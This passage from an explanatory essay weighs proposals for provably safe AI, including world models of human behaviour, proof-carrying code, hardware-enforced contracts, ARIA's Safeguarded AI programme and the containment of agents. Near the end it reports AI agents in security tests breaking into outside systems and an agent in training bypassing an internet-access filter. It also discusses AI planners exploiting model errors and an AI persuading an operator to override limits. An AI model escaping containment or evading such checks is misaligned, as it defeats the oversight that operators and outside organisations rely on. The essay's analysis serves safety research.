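By the 2024 measure, always giving the most common answer would score about 75 per cent (59.3/79.5). The interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency, which is a real achievement. Part of this gain is retrieval, because the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about another four in ten.

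Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on new questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used data from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), in which more than 2,000 people each answered over 500 questions. Simulated copies of these people, or "digital twins", had been 72 per cent accurate on questions held back from the data, which was 88 per cent of the people's own consistency when they answered the same questions again. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and gave their twins the same questions.

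Accuracy was defined as one minus the average gap between twin and person, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Over all outcomes, the twins scored 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy. They helped somewhat in ranking people, but the average correlation between twins and people was only 0.20. Newer base models did not help much, and Centaur did worse than the standard GPT-4.1.

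The twins also differed consistently from people. They knew more, chose the rational answer more often and expressed more trust in technology. They showed a strong *default effect*, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a classic experiment that the language model's training data probably described, but not in a newly designed one. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than those of the real participants.

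Park and colleagues found these distortions in their 2026 version when the simulations had only demographic facts. Adding interview and survey data reduced the distortions by about half but eliminated none of them. For example, the spread of answers rose from 70 to 87 per cent of the real spread, and the simulations now agreed with the actual person more often than with a generic one. The two studies are compatible because Park and colleagues predicted attitudes that a long interview often touches on, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations.

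The remaining gap in spread matters a great deal for a safety proof, because a simulator can match most people's survey answers and still miss most of the people who come to harm. Suppose reactions to a message follow a bell curve, and the message harms only readers whose reaction is more than three standard deviations above the average. It would harm about 1,350 readers out of a million. A model with 87 per cent of the true spread would predict about 280, and one with 70 per cent would predict nine.

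Simulations of attitudes are also more accurate than simulations of decisions. Park and colleagues had participants play five games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interview and survey data were off by 0.29 on average, no better than predicting that everyone would make the average choice (0.28). When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

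Experiments that change what people read come closest to testing the effect of a chatbot's message. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with both people and simulations. The simulations ranked the effects well by size but typically exaggerated them by a factor of almost five. An engineer might use the simulated effects as a cautious bound if simulations always exaggerated, but five experiments can't guarantee that they do.

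### Accurate models that nobody can read

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both readable and highly accurate, and the tests of Centaur fit that doubt. The psychologists' specialised models are readable, typically with a few named parameters, such as how strongly a person dislikes losing money. Centaur predicts better than these models in almost every experiment of the kinds it was trained on, but nobody can read its 70 billion parameters. The number of claims in a conversation is an even simpler predictor, but it predicts the average effect on a group, not what one reader will do.

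In a narrow task, researchers can sometimes get a model that is both readable and accurate. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find the choices that a simple rule for comparing products got wrong, and revised the rule until it predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. But the revised rule covers one kind of choice, while someone using a chatbot might want advice on choosing a product, a treatment or a lawyer, and a few messages later on whether to move abroad.

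A model that accurately predicts how all kinds of people respond to what an AI says would have to be a general intelligence. To predict what an experienced programmer will type when she sees a particular bug, the model has to produce the fix. The same goes for a doctor's diagnosis or a lawyer's argument, so the model could do whatever the people it simulates can do. An engineer who uses it to prove a chatbot safe relies on a system as capable and as opaque as the chatbot, and needs separate grounds to trust the model.

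Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can become dangerous, because a dangerous system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. The persuasion experiments fit this argument, since the AI changed people's opinions more than any group of experts could. But they support only the claim that accurate models are possible, because no one could read from the AI a description of how people would respond.

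A simulator of people can be used to estimate whether a chatbot's messages will harm them, but its estimates are only a proxy for actual harm. If developers train the chatbot to send messages that the simulator rates as harmless, they also reward harmful messages that it misclassifies. A more accurate simulator leaves fewer such errors to exploit, but it is also more useful to fraudsters. A fraudster could test thousands of messages on a simulated pensioner, then send the real pensioner the one that most often persuaded the simulated one to transfer her savings.

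## The guaranteed-safe AI proposals and the dispute over their scope

Proving that a chatbot is safe requires a model of its readers, and nobody has one that is both accurate and understandable to humans. Some advocates of proofs about AI nevertheless aim to model everything that affects human safety, including people. Critics doubt that this can work even for machines. Over four years, the best-funded effort has changed its first targets from power grids to software.

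### A model good enough to end the danger

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, set out an early plan in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. People would use AI to build a world model from scientific knowledge and would specify which outcomes are unacceptable. They would then train a system to plan inside the model, and prove that its plans avoid those outcomes before letting it act. The purpose was to end what he calls the acute risk period, the time when somebody could build an AI that causes a catastrophe.

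The plan depends on the *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis*, which is that it is feasible to train a purely descriptive and predictive world model that covers enough of the important processes accurately enough to end the acute risk period. The hypothesis also requires that a group of people fully understand the model, in the way that scientists understand existing science. No one person has to understand all of it, so a chemist could check the chemistry and an epidemiologist the spread of disease.

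Kolly and Segerie explain that the world model would not have to answer open questions in particle physics, because the verifier would reject any plan that might interfere with a particle accelerator. The model would start at the chemistry of molecules and work upwards, with detail only where a plan needs it. For a robot in a room, it can usually ignore molecules unless someone is running a chemistry experiment there. But Kolly and Segerie write that nobody knows how much of the living world and human civilisation the model would have to include. They rank the project among the most ambitious in the history of science, although Dalrymple believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

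The model would also represent ignorance by using a set of probabilities for each event instead of one, and the proof would have to hold for the worst of them. Suppose a plan fails 10 per cent of the time in rain and 1 per cent of the time in dry weather, and the chance of rain is between 20 and 40 per cent. The worst case is a 40 per cent chance of rain, so the proof can guarantee a failure rate of at most 4.6 per cent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1). This method handles a known quantity with an uncertain value, but not a process that nobody thought to include, as Kolly and Segerie acknowledge.

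davidad considered the hypothesis plausible, and argued that if it were false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would be a flop and not a catastrophe. That would be true if the model visibly failed to predict things. But the planners' model of the western North American grid had looked adequate until the day of the blackout, and Boeing's assumption about pilots passed its simulator tests. A model can also fail by being wrong only in conditions that its builders haven't yet met.

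### Contracts that hardware enforces

A year later, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a broader claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They wrote that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems can be precisely modelled as formal systems, and that people can then define exact limits on what may happen in them.

Their method relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof in standard mathematics, however long. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and the small checker would accept or reject it. Tegmark and Omohundro call the result *proof-carrying code*. They extend the idea to machines through *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware checks a condition before a device acts. A graphics chip would not run uncertified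 programs, and a plane would not fly into a building. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that the aim was to make harm impossible according to the laws of physics.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro use a theorem by Kurt Gödel to argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough for safety. The theorem says that any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Because computers have only finitely many states, they argue, a safety property without a proof can be violated, and a capable enough AI may find a way to do it. The argument depends on the axioms somebody has written for the computer. If those axioms leave out, say, that a chip reveals secrets through the power it draws, an attacker can violate a property that has a proof.

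Tegmark and Omohundro's list of research problems is more cautious than the claim about formal systems. It includes bounding the error when engineers treat a lock or a motor as a computation, and proving that sensors report correctly. It also includes a framework for "provably compliant governance", which would give people and companies incentives to take account of each other. They hope that networks of contracts could eliminate situations in which everyone does worse by acting selfishly.

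Suppose such a contract makes a factory pay for every kilogram of soot that a sensor records in its chimney. Hardware can enforce the payment, but the amount of soot the factory then produces depends on its owner, and the right price depends on how people value clean air. The medical match and the TerraUSD swap were also formal rules, and proofs about them didn't cover what the participants would do.

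Even the digital examples involve people. Tegmark and Omohundro call it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but an attacker who talks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials and so meets this specification. Because Tegmark and Omohundro worry about persuasion, they want hardware, not a few officials, to decide when a weapon can fire. But people still have to write and change the rules. They suggest formal voting procedures for this, and an AI could try to persuade the voters too.

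### A machine that makes DNA

One example in the guaranteed-safe AI proposals is a machine that makes DNA to order and would not operate without a proof of safety. Critics who work with formal methods have used this example to argue that the proposals' overall goal cannot be achieved.

They object that proofs concern symbols, so a proof about the machine applies to a described device with certain parts connected in a certain way. A mathematician anywhere can check the reasoning, but only someone who inspects the machine can tell whether it matches the description and whether anyone has altered it since. The proof therefore needs continuing physical inspection, which makes it much less convenient.

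They also consider the main threats too complex to model. Whether a strand of DNA is dangerous depends on what it does in a human body over months or years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated twenty minutes in the life of one cell, and they chose an unusually simple one because a human cell would have been too hard to simulate.

A complete model would still need the body's initial state, which nobody can measure either. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes, and it would show how the cells connect but not what they are doing.

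Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software testing program, reaches a similar conclusion in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He points out that biologists don't know what much of human DNA does, and says a proof of safety would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

These objections are strongest against the specification "this product is safe for humans". A manufacturer could prove something narrower, for example that the machine never makes a sequence unless an approved reviewer has signed the order. Tegmark and Omohundro's contracts can check signatures, and neither the program nor the proof has to model cells. The reviewer then has to answer the biological question, and may get it wrong.

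Young (2025) reaches a similar position from theory in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*. He argues that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as harm is necessarily incomplete, and proposes safety bounds that hardware enforces whatever state the software is in. A fuse, for example, melts when the current is too high, whether the cause is a kettle, a short circuit or a malicious program.

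### What known physics settles

Advocates reply that the fundamental laws are not in doubt. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the known particles and forces account for everything in ordinary life. His claim covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than about ten electronvolts, so processes in DNA machines and human cells fall far below that limit.

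This answers a critic who fears a surprise from undiscovered physics, but not one who says that the known equations are too hard to solve for a human body and that nobody can measure the starting conditions. Advocates point out that a proof need not simulate anything, as when conservation of energy is used to prove that a ball will never bounce above a certain height. That works for a ball, but nobody knows a similar quantity that limits how ill a person can become. Even for machines, engineers look up the strength of steel in tables of measurements instead of deriving it from quantum mechanics, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls sound abstractions of physical laws "challenging to construct".

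The better reply is that no method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop, but engineers don't need one if they choose to write only programs that are easy to prove things about. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this argument to AI. They expect neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, which other tools would then turn into ordinary, provable code.

In his 2023 talk, Tegmark described a small success. His group trained a network to add binary numbers, then used an automatic procedure to extract the algorithm as a Python program. They proved with the verification tool Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data.

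Addition is a favourable case because everyone agrees on the right answer and can state it in a line. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* illustrates where the method may stop working with the example of a physicist who can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the process by which she recognises her mother. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code will match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and notes that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Engineers can also choose how a DNA machine is designed, but not how its customers' bodies are.

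Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that guaranteed-safe AI moves the problem without solving it. Developers must now show that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound, instead of showing that the AI is safe. He would prefer them to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

Replacing one question with another can still be very useful, though, when the new question is easier. The proof about the stop sign replaced "will this car stop?" with "can it always decelerate at 4 m/s²?", which a tester can investigate on a wet road without knowing anything about the controller. For a chatbot, the proof would replace "does its advice do harm?" with "is this model of its readers accurate?", which is no easier to answer.

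### The price of model error

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complex to model, and offer three replies. One is that the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability through the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is again the chance of a model error at each step and n is the number of steps. This is the same bound that gave a poor result for ten cut-ins in traffic.

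The result depends heavily on ε. A system that takes one step per second takes 86,400 in a day:

| ε | Guarantee after one day |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.92 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.42 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0002 |

Even the first of these is practically worthless after a year. Keeping a 99 per cent guarantee for a year would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Somebody also has to establish ε. A tester who sees no error in N steps can say with 95 per cent confidence that ε is below about 3/N, if all the steps resemble each other. To show that ε is below 10⁻⁶, she needs three million steps without an error, which takes 35 days at one step per second. To show with the same confidence that a year without error is 99 per cent likely, she needs about 300 years of error-free steps. A manufacturer can collect that much data in one year by running 300 identical brakes, but a central bank has no set of identical economies to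 test.

Social models have a further difficulty, because their errors come in long spells. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts had small errors for years before the pandemic, then large ones for more than two years. A tester working in the calm years would have measured a tiny ε. A day within a calm spell is safer than the formula suggests, but the tester can rely on this only if she knows the spell is calm.

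The AI system itself can raise ε. An ordinary user meets the model's errors by chance, while a system that searches for plans tends to find the ones the model wrongly approves. Suppose the model mistakes one harmful plan in 100,000 for a harmless one. If the system proposes a million harmful plans, about ten will receive valid proofs. The attackers who drained Balancer's pool found its rounding error by a similar search. If testers had measured ε on ordinary customers, their estimate would have been far too low for the attackers.

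Research on learned models offers partial help. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work on learned models whose error can be measured, and proposes that agents keep refining and checking their models as they act. Measuring the error gives evidence for ε in place of a guess, at least where the agent has collected data. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe. Errors can also enter through the sensors, the system's memory, its planning or the execution of its commands, and can persist when the system updates itself. An estimate of ε would have to include all of these errors.

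### One plan and all plans

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a dangerous AI would show that accurate world models are possible, since it could carry out complicated plans reliably.

The argument is sound for the knowledge that the dangerous plan itself requires, but a safety proof needs more because it has to cover everything the system might do. A burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window, while an owner who wants to be sure that nobody can get in has to know about every possible way into the house.

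Proving that a message is safe can take far more knowledge than using one to commit fraud. Suppose one reader in a thousand would send money in response to a certain message. A fraudster who sends it to 10,000 people is practically certain to find a victim, without knowing anything about the other readers. Someone who wants to prove that nobody will send money has to know how all 10,000 would respond. The fraudster can also change the message if it fails, whereas the proof has to be right before the message is sent.

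The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives the argument some support, because it shows that broadly competent agents must encode accurate probabilities. But a dangerous system may need to succeed at only one goal, and even a broadly competent agent can be wrong about rare events such as accidents.

A bound on all plans can nevertheless be simpler than any one of them. If every way of starting a machine needs the same key, the guard only has to know about the key. The hardware contracts that Tegmark and Omohundro propose rely on such bottlenecks and would start with nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and the chips that run AI. It is difficult to find a bottleneck that every harmful plan has to pass, since advice, for example, can reach people through any screen, phone or friend.

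### Assumptions in the open

The remaining reply is that the objection applies to every strategy for making AI safe, because they all rest on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably no method can ensure it.

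They are right that testing also rests on assumptions. A company that tests its chatbot on a thousand volunteers assumes that later users will resemble them. Writing the assumption down lets critics challenge it, as the NTSB challenged Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

Strategies differ, however, in how much they have to assume. Controllers in chemical plants can use rough models because they measure the temperature and correct it. A company could likewise release a chatbot to a hundred people and check for harm before releasing it to a thousand. The company would have to notice harm in time and be able to undo it, but it wouldn't have to predict what each user will do. This approach gives no guarantee. So the reply defends explicit models against people who think they make no assumptions, but it doesn't show that a guarantee is the best goal when the model is poor.

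Somebody also has to read the explicit assumptions. Kolly and Segerie expected people to check the world model line by line, and davidad took encouragement from Google's billions of lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people. But code reviewers can run the code to see whether it works, and there is no such test for a line about how voters respond to a rumour.

### ARIA's change of course

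Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. His programme there, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical areas with mathematical guarantees. It focused first on *cyber-physical* systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Each AI would work behind a "gatekeeper", a verified check that its output had to pass. The demonstrations were meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

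In November 2025 the programme changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI systems had improved faster than he expected. He had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper method, but now expected general systems to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA cancelled the selection of that team shortly before applications closed. It decided to spend more on the mathematical tools and extend them from control systems to software, hardware and less formal knowledge.

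Dalrymple preferred a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires but now often send their signals over the internet, where AI gives more attackers the skills to interfere. He also expected faster results from a firewall, since people learn sooner whether software works than whether a new kind of power grid does.

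In the second *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis (May 2026), Nora Ammann, now the programme director, reports that £18 million moved from training AI to building tools. She also considers an international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient. The programme starts with cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. If the tools work well, they should then spread to energy, transport and medical devices.

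Her thesis also covers models of epidemics, ecosystems, the climate and the economy, where Ammann writes that the evidence is mixed and the causal structure uncertain, so the work may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". A consistent model of the economy would presumably only need to be free of contradictions, so that its banks and households face the same interest rate and every purchase is also a sale. It would not have to predict what happens when a central bank raises interest rates, as a correct model would.

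Consistency is useful, and the Bank of England kept its COMPASS model partly because it made the accounts add up. But Lucas's economist, who expected a permanent gain from 6 per cent inflation, also had a consistent equation, so a proof of consistency would not have exposed the error.

Neither document says the change was made because people can't be modelled, and the list of possible applications has grown since 2024. The change is in how much is promised for the harder fields. The 2024 paper allowed weaker models for the social world than for engineering, and the 2026 thesis makes explicit that verification may have to establish less for the social world.

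Ammann also accepts part of what the critics say. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must be able to understand and audit them. She lists as an open problem how a regulator can know that a proof is about the system under review.

### Rules that hold by construction

Software's rules are human inventions, like those of a market, but they hold as reliably as physical laws, so software is neither a physics-dominated domain nor a social one. Chip designers decide what an "add" instruction does and then build circuits that do it, so nobody has to discover the rule. The rule is also invariant under intervention, because the instruction gives the same result no matter which person or AI calls it.

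The objections to the DNA proof are therefore much weaker for a program. A program is made of symbols, so a proof can use its exact text. Anyone can also copy its starting state exactly, which nobody can do for a brain. Complexity is still a problem, but it comes from the program's design, and programmers can reduce it by writing simpler programs.

Ammann cites evidence that formal verification works in practice. HACMS, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, used formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by hired experts on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. The proofs took enormous effort, which grew quickly with the size of the code.

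AI is reducing that cost. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in one year. When AI systems wrote both the code and the proof, they succeeded in 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in the programming language Rust and 27 per cent in the proof language Lean. Failed attempts do no harm because the checker rejects them and the AI can try again.

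Some developers now write world models as programs. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) argues that if people declare the rules of a system exactly and a verified program reproduces them, planning with that program adds no error, so any remaining error lies in the declared rules or in perception. In a warehouse, for example, such a program could track every recorded movement of a box perfectly, but if a worker puts the box on shelf 5 and types "4", the program will still send the robot to the wrong shelf.

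The advantage is also limited to the verified program. If an AI agent is allowed to send ordinary requests to other computers, a harmless-looking sequence of requests might trigger an unknown flaw in one of those computers. To rule this out, the proof would have to include the code of every computer the agent could reach. A developer can avoid that by preventing the agent from reaching any of them.

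### Agents that were supposedly isolated

Isolation would also simplify proofs in other domains. If an AI can affect only a small, well-understood part of the world, the model has to describe only that part. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open which containment methods a developer uses.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The tests were supposed to keep the agents away from real targets. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had bypassed a filter restricting its internet access. Neither company had offered a formal proof that these agents were harmless. Such a proof would have failed if its model contained only the test environment, because the model would not have included outside computers.

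"The agent cannot reach the internet" is an empirical claim about cables, settings, passwords and the software that enforces them, and any guarantee that relies on it is limited by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a proof shows that an agent does harm with a probability of one in a billion as long as it stays inside the test environment, but one environment in a thousand has a faulty setting. The proof doesn't cover the agent in a faulty environment, so the overall guarantee can be no better than about one in a thousand.

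This assumption is easier to check than most. Engineers can verify the firewall's code, unplug a cable, or run a monitor that stops the agent at the first unexpected message. Like all runtime monitors, this one may act too late, because the first message may already have done the damage. Disconnecting the machine is more dependable than filtering its messages, because a filter has to recognise every forbidden one.

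Cutting an AI off from the people who read its answers would make it useless, but developers can limit what it sends them. For example, they can restrict an AI that controls a boiler to sending one number, a valve setting between 0 and 100, to a machine that rejects everything else. If the AI may also explain the setting to the operator in prose, it can try to persuade her to override the limit.
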